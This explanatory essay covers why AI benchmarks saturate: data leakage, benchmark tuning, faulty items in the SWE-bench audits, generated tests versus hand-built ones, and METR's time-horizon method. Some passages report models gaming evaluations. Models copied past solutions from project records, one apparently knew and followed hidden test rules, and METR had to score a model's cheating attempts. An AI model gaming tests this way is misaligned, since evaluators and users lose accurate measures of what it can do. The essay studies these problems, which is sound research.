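If models have outgrown a test, they should do just as well on new items of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this with GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. They paid people to write new word problems without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers differed. The researchers also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. The resulting set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

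This experiment requires the new problems to be as difficult as the GSM8K ones, so Zhang and colleagues tested both sets on people. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, did worse on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The best models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing, so their high GSM8K scores reflected real skill at this kind of problem.

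Models whose scores didn't drop may still have seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems anyway, so leaked answers add little. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found a similar split in a smaller check. It replaced the names in ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, so that an "animal" became an "angel". Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse, while the much smaller Falcon3 10B did significantly worse.

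Leakage can raise scores without changing the order of the models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on 3,691 items from four benchmarks, using both the original wording and a paraphrase. A model that has memorised an item should do better on the original. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

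To check that the method could detect leakage, Xiao and Cheng applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. Those models gained about 19 points on the original wording relative to the paraphrase, and one fell 17 places on GSM8K when the paraphrases replaced the originals. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but testing with newly written items did. With newly written items, the rankings of the 47 public models still had a correlation of 0.972.

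This is good evidence for the models in the study, which are now old and come from families such as Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen1.5, but weaker evidence about the top of a leaderboard. When 47 models range from poor to good, the correlation stays near 1 even if the best few change places, yet a shift of three places can change which company leads.

Xiao and Cheng also point out that leakage changes models' ranking only when some models have much more of it than others. By late 2026, leakage clearly differed this much among some base models, which are models trained on large amounts of text but not yet turned into assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question,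 any options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the input.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval this way, 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. It even reproduced a typo in one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval, less than 1% of GSM8K and nothing from OpenBookQA. Recitation is much stronger evidence of leakage than a drop in scores on new items, which can have other causes. ERNIE's results also cast some doubt on Esposito and Zhang's suggestion that leakage mostly affects easy items, because the model recited 35% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only 7% of MMLU.

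It is less clear how much the leaks raised ERNIE's scores. When the study rescores the four models with every recited item marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last. But this also removes credit for items ERNIE could have solved unaided. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items still count. So ERNIE solved about 86% of the items it had not recited, compared with 92% of those it had. Some of the 86% may come from memory too, since a model can know an answer without reciting the whole item. Still, ERNIE is probably much better at GSM8K than 17% suggests, and the study doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four.

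Controlled training gives a cleaner estimate of contamination's effect on small models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples. A version trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average further, to 61.2%. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that even a single copy of the MATH test in the training data lowered models' error below the level that the fitted trend predicts for unlimited clean training. The largest of those models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and further training on fresh data weakened the effect.

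### Tuning to a known target

Even if no test items have leaked, a developer can raise a score by training on thousands of similar problems, matching the expected answer format, or guessing what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for this.

Researchers had a similar worry when thousands of papers reused the same ImageNet test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images and ran existing models on them. Scores fell, possibly because the new images were harder, but the order of the models largely held. If newer models had gained their lead by fitting quirks of the old images, they should have lost it on the new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls that consistency remarkable and describes a related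 study of Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, where teams' rankings on public leaderboards were similar to their rankings on private data.

Heavy reuse of a test may harm rankings more today than it did with ImageNet. Most ImageNet researchers trained on the images that came with the benchmark, while today's developers choose their own training data and can produce as much of it as they like. One company may tune hard for a particular test and another not at all, which would change the ranking.

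The rankings in Xiao and Cheng's study held up, but for older models. For newer ones, the most relevant test is MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in 2026. It takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE, changes their requirements or starting code, and updates the automatic tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. The researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

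| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These drops are larger than any in GSM1k, and the models are much stronger than those of 2024. Part of the difference could come from harder tasks. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points because the new wording was harder. GSM1k has human solving rates to rule this out, but the comparison with MaxxBench has no such check. The two models kept their order, but with 89 tasks each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and two models are too few to show whether rankings hold in general.

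Some apparent tuning may also be leakage. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents computer tasks and grades them with hidden tests. One task is to write four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the instructions don't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A model that knows music theory might guess those. But Kimi-K3.1-Pro also stated apparent hidden rules while working normally on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A model judge identified these cases, so some may be mistakes. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule. The model kept following the old rule, which guessing explains less well.

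New items don't always expose tuning. A developer who trains a model on a million synthetic word problems will get equally high scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. The model has learned to solve such problems, and the score is misleading only if somebody takes it as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general. Detecting this kind of tuning requires different kinds of test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, which may be sensible if their customers want different things.

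Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the general decline in benchmarks' usefulness comes from tuning. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimisation against a fixed target would explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, and why keeping test data private made no visible difference, but they say they can't identify the cause from their data. Ordinary growth in capability would produce the same pattern.

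### Faulty items and the two SWE-bench audits

If a share f of the items can't be passed, the S-shaped curve levels off at 1 − f instead of 100%, which can look like stagnation.

SWE-bench, from 2023, is the best-documented case. Its problems are software issues that programmers had already resolved, and two groups of tests that the model doesn't see check the model's solution. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while the other checks that everything else still works. Some tests required details missing from the issue description, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

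Gains in the best score had slowed to six points in six months when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. The audit focused on the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems: 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

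In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one bug.

A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for some problems. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unclear how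 much memorization raised each model's score.

Faulty problems and leaked answers can partly hide each other's effects on a score. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, which leaves 418 sound ones. Suppose a model scores 80% by passing 400 problems, including 31 faulty ones that it passed from memory. It has solved 369 of the sound problems, or 88%, leaving 12% unsolved. Judged by its score alone, it would seem to be less than four points from 83.6%, the highest score possible without memorized answers.

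OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-bench Pro did not last long either. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Taken at face value, that pace implies that scores on a benchmark would rise from 10% to 90% in less than 14 months.

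The same report estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers also looked at each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

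OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy because their tests let an incomplete repair pass. The agents found this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%.

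This also partly explains how a model could score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken. Even if the tasks that are too easy aren't counted as broken, roughly 23% to 25% of the benchmark still is, which would limit scores to 75% to 77%. Models must have passed some of those remaining broken tasks by guessing what the tests required, remembering it, or looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

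### What a fresh supply of items can repair

New items are the right remedy for leakage, but only until they leak too, so a method that can produce a new set for every model release has a clear advantage over a benchmark written once. New items also help when developers have tuned a model to particular tasks, as MaxxBench suggests. They don't help when developers have tuned it to the test's format and the new items keep that format.

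Whether new items reduce the share of faulty ones depends on where they come from. SWE-bench Pro's tasks were new, harder and in more languages, but they came from the same kind of source as those in SWE-bench Verified, and a larger share of them were faulty. A method that produces a thousand items an hour can produce 300 broken ones an hour, so more production requires more inspection. OpenAI found that AI agents can now do much of this inspection, although the engineers in its audit still marked more tasks as broken than the agents did.

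Adding new items of the same difficulty does not offset growth in capability. To keep the best models near the middle of the curve, items would have to get about 0.6 units harder every year for as long as growth continues at that rate. Esposito and Zhang assume that each increase takes human writers more effort than the last, because fewer experts can write a question that the best models fail.

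## Does the lesson that general methods win apply to evaluation?

If each increase in difficulty takes human writers more effort than the last, an obvious alternative is to have computers write the tests, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Supporters of this idea can cite a famous argument by Richard Sutton, a researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), but Sutton was writing about how to build AI systems, not how to test them.

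### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation soon becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

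He gives four examples. Most chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first told programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later got much better results from deep learning, which finds its own features in the data.

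Sutton concluded that building knowledge into AI systems always helps in the short term, but that the gains then plateau and the approach can even hold progress back. He argued that building in knowledge and developing general methods compete for researchers' time, not that they are incompatible.

The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton's lesson. Stockfish's developers borrowed deep learning from a rival program, Leela, but used a model hundreds of times smaller, and Stockfish then beat Leela. This shows that the largest model doesn't always win, but Stockfish still uses the two methods that Sutton recommends, learning and search. Its small model replaced human-made rules for judging positions, and it works inside a search.

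### The same argument about tests

Applied to evaluation, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models improve as computation grows.
2. People's ability to write good tests does not speed up at the same rate.
3. Some methods turn computation into good tests, so they do speed up.
4. Those methods will therefore stay useful longer than hand-built benchmarks.

This argument is a reconstruction, and different writers have defended different parts of it. Peike Li comes closest to defending all of it, in a blog post on the bitter lesson that lists evaluation among the next kinds of work that scale will take over. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) proposed that model judges could construct evaluation tasks themselves, since fixed test sets get contaminated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defends the second premise, arguing that writing and verifying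 tasks takes too much time and money for updates to keep pace with frontier models. The blog post *SOYA* denies that any universal test exists, but welcomes YourBench, a Hugging Face tool that generates a test from a user's own documents, because it makes specialised tests affordable.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) draw the opposite lesson in *The bitter lesson of LLM evals*. They argue that evaluation improves when people define more carefully what they want to measure, and that more computation can't replace this work. Their company, Baseten, sells help with defining evaluations, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Wei, who sells no such product, is also wary. He finds model-generated tests useful for quick experiments but wouldn't rely on them for a benchmark that has to last.

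### Faster models, slower test-writers

The first premise is mostly right, though computation isn't the only cause of progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) asks whether benchmarks saturate simply because people build larger models, and cites recent work arguing that bigger models are not reliably better. A fixed test eventually stops being useful whatever the cause of progress, but the cause matters for the third premise. If much of the progress comes from better training methods, a language model that writes questions will benefit from it, but a puzzle-generating program won't, even with more computation.

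The second premise is wrong if it means that people can't write enough tests. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,000 non-English benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024. Easier questions are not scarce either because, as Esposito and Zhang point out, many people can write and check them. Only valid questions that the best models fail are scarce.

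Expert scoring is also hard to speed up. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, relies on experts to grade the answers. It acknowledges that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the original experts become unavailable, because a new group would give different scores. Without the original experts, adding a model would mean repeating the whole study.

The premise is weaker for people who use AI to build or check benchmarks. OpenAI's agents did much of the inspection in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, and question writers can use models to discard questions that are too easy. A benchmark made this way is still hand-built in the sense that people choose the items, but its makers also benefit from cheaper computation.

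### Who keeps the score?

The third premise is the most doubtful. In Sutton's examples, researchers could tell whether a method worked without trusting the method. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that it is clear who has won a game of chess or Go, that researchers can compare a speech recogniser's output with a written text, and that people can easily label most images. An evaluation has no such outside measure, because it is supposed to be the measure.

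The success of general methods in speech and vision relied partly on hand-built benchmarks, which showed that those methods were better. People had to write the transcripts and label the images, so the tests depended on human knowledge even when the systems no longer had it built in. This makes both fields awkward examples for anyone who wants to do without hand-built tests.

Sutton had considered this problem by 2001, when he proposed in *Self Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system can build up reliable knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. He noted that the chess computer Deep Blue could check its choice of move by searching, but couldn't assess its method of scoring positions, which came from people. A day earlier, Sutton (2001) had observed that a fact can be very short to state but very complex to verify, such as the fact that there is a book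 on the table.

By this principle, computation should produce good tests where a computer can check the answers, as in logic puzzles and some mathematics. It should do worse where checking an answer takes as much expertise as giving one, as with a medical opinion or a business plan.

A second difference from chess is that the models taking a test improve as computers become cheaper, whereas Kasparov didn't. A method that generates tests has to improve as fast as the models do to keep its tests equally hard for them. It has an advantage if making a problem is easier than solving it. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product is very hard. Essay questions may not offer this advantage.

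### Computation as a measuring tool

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* provides some of the best evidence for the third premise. It tests whether the way a model solves easy items predicts how well it would do on hard ones. An item counted as easy if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. A model judge compared pairs of correct solutions to these items, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict each new model's capability, measured separately on harder items.

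For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error of these predictions was 0.26, about a fifth of the error without the judge. Three ways of using the solutions that took less computation, such as measuring their length and style, had errors of 0.86 to 1.01. The predictions also tended to become more accurate as the judge compared more items and more models, as a general method should when given more computation.

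However, the comparison favors the judge, because the baseline gives every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models and ignores the general tendency of new models to be better. The method also had trouble with novelty. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests covering the half-years from early 2024 to early 2026, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method still needed hand-built benchmarks to supply the easy items, their answers, and the hard items used to check the predictions.

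### More scores, same bias

A method can produce more and more scores without making them more valid. Suppose a model judge decides whether answers are good. Let p be the true share of good answers, t the share of good answers the judge accepts, and f the share of bad answers it accepts. Then

measured score = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers from two models. Model A gives good answers 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 20% of its bad ones, so it scores 62%. Model B gives good answers 55% of the time, but its bad answers sound convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them, so it scores 67.5%. Using a million questions instead of a thousand would not correct the ranking, but it would make people more confident in it.

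Real judges have biases that could cause this. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including a preference for longer answers, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. That model is from early 2025, so newer judges may do better, but the researchers concluded that the problem did not depend on the model's capability. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that relying on a single judge biases a benchmark towards that judge's style.

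If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for p:

p = (measured score − f) / (t − f)

This again gives 60% and 55% for the two models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two rates in a more elaborate method, which can let them vary between kinds of output. But someone has to measure the rates, usually by having people grade some of the answers.

More computation can also improve judging. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict, instead of only reading the answer and the material supplied with it. This should help most where there is something to check, such as whether a program runs.

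### Rogers's loophole

Anna Rogers, a language-processing researcher, questions in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) whether language models show that computation beats human knowledge. Rogers observes that Sutton was talking about the knowledge that researchers build into a system. This leaves a loophole for the knowledge in the training data, and language models depend on enormous amounts of human-written text. Sutton himself said in 2025 that these models use massive computation and also incorporate a lot of human knowledge.

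Rogers thinks chess and Go are misleading examples, because a program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to learn from, and get equally reliable information from all of them. Text has none of these advantages. She doesn't think synthetic text solves the problem, since the model that generates it was also trained on text written by people. Synthetic text can teach another model the format of a task, such as what a summary looks like, but it can't supply new facts.

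Her argument is about training, but it suggests an objection to automated tests, which may look as if they run on computation alone because people contributed their knowledge earlier. A language model that writes questions draws on human knowledge from its training data. Its instructions add more, because someone had to specify what the test should measure and what counts as hard. If another model grades the answers, its standards also come largely from people.

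The objection is strongest where a test needs knowledge that isn't in the training data. Rogers emphasises that the world keeps changing and that large datasets cover common patterns well but miss many rare ones. If a rare legal problem is missing from a model's training data, the model is unlikely to write a good question about it, and any tested models trained on similar data will have the same gap. The test would then miss the kind of weakness it should find.

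Rogers limits her claim to areas where human knowledge is a big part of what is being modelled, as opposed to physics or abstract logic. Her objection therefore matters much less for logic puzzles that a program can generate and check, in much the way it generates chess games.

Rogers also mentions that OpenAI had exclusive access to FrontierMath data when it reported its results, and takes this as a sign that expert-written material for a specific task is still the best way to improve a model. This is weak evidence, because access doesn't prove that OpenAI used the data to raise its score. Rogers also notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

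### Human effort moves elsewhere

A defender of general methods can accept nearly all of this. A method can rely on human knowledge and still outlast a hand-built benchmark, as long as it needs less new human work for each new test. Li describes human knowledge as moving "upstream" while machines take over the layers below, and Econlib, an economics website, made a similar point about AI development in February 2026. In evaluation, people would specify what to measure and then check samples of the computer's output, rather than write the test items themselves.

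Even O'Neill and his colleagues, who call their approach "scaling care", work this way and use computation for most of the repeated tasks. An expert marks representative outputs as pass or fail and explains why. The company then breaks those explanations into narrow questions, such as whether the source supports a particular claim, and has groups of small models answer them for thousands of outputs.

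Checking a sample scales well because the sample doesn't have to grow with the test. If 30% of generated items are faulty, a random sample of 400 will estimate that share with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, whether the test has ten thousand items or ten million.

Knowing how many items are faulty doesn't reveal which ones, though, and this matters more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the items are faulty and no model can pass them. If the best model solves half of the sound items, faulty ones account for about a tenth of its failures. Once it solves 95% of the sound items, they account for more than half. People then have to inspect the failures one by one, including the items that take the most expertise to judge. Inspection may still miss faults. Three engineers had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI later found faults in about 16% of them.

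It is also tempting to use too small a human sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 test items for code quality, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The researchers call this a real weakness, because a judge that agrees with those labels is mostly agreeing with another model. With only 15 human-scored cases, an agreement rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

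The people who check samples can also limit an evaluation. In a 2025 essay quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argued that a system trained on experts' opinions of its actions can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate, so they recommend learning from what happens in the world. An evaluation that depends on expert approval has a similar problem once models know more than the experts, and this applies to hand-built benchmarks at least as much as to generated ones.

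### What each side should expect

The two sides make different predictions:

| | If Sutton's lesson applies to evaluation | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests saturate first | Hand-built ones, because generated tests get harder with each edition | Generated ones, because models master the generator's patterns; equally hard expert tests last longer |
| Where costs rise | In writing items that frontier models fail; human hours per generated edition stay flat or fall | In specifying and checking generated items, until this costs about as much as writing them |
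| Whether generated and expert tests agree | They keep ranking models in much the same order, even when a new kind of model appears | They agree at first, then diverge, especially among the best models |

Akhtar and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of benchmark don't settle the first row. Even the lower saturation of expert-curated benchmarks fits both columns, because Sutton also expects methods built on human knowledge to do better in the short term.

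A better study would follow both kinds of test, matched for initial difficulty, through several generations of models and record the human hours spent on each edition. For the third row, researchers should compare rankings among the top few models. They would also need to keep commissioning new expert tests for the comparison, even if generated tests had replaced them for everything else.

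## Do tests whose difficulty can be raised last longer?

Some tests have a difficulty setting, so people can make them harder without redesigning them. A program that generates puzzles can generate larger ones, and a test made of programming jobs can use longer ones. Such a test might never saturate if people could keep raising the difficulty as models improve, but the setting has limits, each increase takes resources, and the harder version may not measure quite the same thing as the easier one.

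### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known test of this kind is METR's time horizon, which uses the time a person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. METR has a suite of self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score. It asks people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Where nobody has succeeded, it estimates the length. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

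p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the length of a task in human working time, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steep the curve is. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 0.6:

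| Length of task | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.6 doublings shorter | 94% |
| 2.4 hours | 2.3 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 12 hours | none | 50% |
| 48 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
| 160 hours | 3.7 doublings longer | 10% |

These numbers are close to those of a real model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) reports a 94% success rate for the same model on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours.

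The formula sets no upper limit on h, so a horizon could reach a month or a year, whereas a score out of 100 is capped. The scale also covers models of very different ability. According to Lee, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, so Opus 4.6's was about 1,440 times as long.

### Where the suite runs out

The scale has no upper limit, but people have to supply the tasks, so any given suite can only measure models up to a certain level. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

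In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

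If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of five tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.25 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. Near the middle of the curve in the example, the chance of success falls by about 15 points with each doubling of task length. An error of 22 points is therefore equivalent to about one and a half doublings, so the estimated horizon would be off by a factor of almost three in either direction.

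The many shorter tasks help less than their number suggests. A task is most informative when its outcome is in doubt. On this kind of curve, its information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success, so the value is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.02 at 98%. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take less than four minutes, and according to the forum post, these add practically nothing. By this formula, all 82 together provide about as much information as six tasks at even odds, and even that much requires a curve fitted to tasks of a few minutes to still have the right shape at 12 hours. The tasks are also related to each other, since they come from only about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

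METR's interval for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate of 12 hours was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody can tell whether the doubling was a real acceleration or a statistical accident.

Gaps in the middle of the suite can also distort horizon estimates. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. That range contained only six samples, mostly from hacking contests, so a weakness in hacking could have looked like an inability to do long tasks.

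Cheating has a larger effect near the top of the suite, where few tasks determine the result. In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, or 4.6 doublings, which would take about a year and a half if horizons double every four months.

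An easy way to keep the same tasks useful for longer is to report the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With b at 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it reaches 16 hours about 2.3 doublings later, or about nine months at four months per doubling. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart showed an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Two more doublings would take it to 16 hours, so reporting the 80% horizon would have kept the tasks useful until roughly the end of the year. The 80% horizon also depends more on the shape of the curve than the 50% horizon does. In March, METR thought its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and found it hard to rule out anything from no change to 50% longer.

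### Human hours as a unit of difficulty

Longer tasks extend a test's life only if they are harder for AI systems, and the time people take to complete a task is an imperfect guide to that. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of human completion time adds the same amount of difficulty. The assumption roughly held for most task lengths, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

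Lengthening a test's tasks may therefore not keep it useful for longer. Moving from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks doubles their length 3.9 times, which should keep the test useful for about 16 more months at four months per doubling. On Fithian's curve, however, the change would have added hardly any difficulty. The curve might have another flat stretch somewhere beyond 16 hours, but five tasks are too few to tell.

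The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis treats each one as exact, although some are based on few attempts and others on none. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

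The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. So the method is much better at tracking progress than at deciding whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, such as a 40-hour week. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time too. Checking this would require data that METR has not released.

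Other critics object to the tasks themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group. He also repeats limitations that METR itself had listed, none of which are removed by making the tasks longer: a computer scores every task, the tasks involve no other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

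Naam compares METR's benchmark with data on how AI performs inside the companies that develop it. After he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three to four times as long.

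Naam finds that the gap is growing, so it can't be corrected for as easily as a constant one could. From June to October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. He relies on extrapolations because METR's suite could no longer measure the newest models well. But if he is right, METR could extend its scale with longer tasks and still learn less and less from it about the work people care about.

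### MirrorCode and larger programs

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR's help and funding, doesn't require timing humans on its tasks. An AI agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*). The agent gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run as often as it likes. The original program serves as both the specification and the answer key, and the builders can make the test harder by choosing a larger program.

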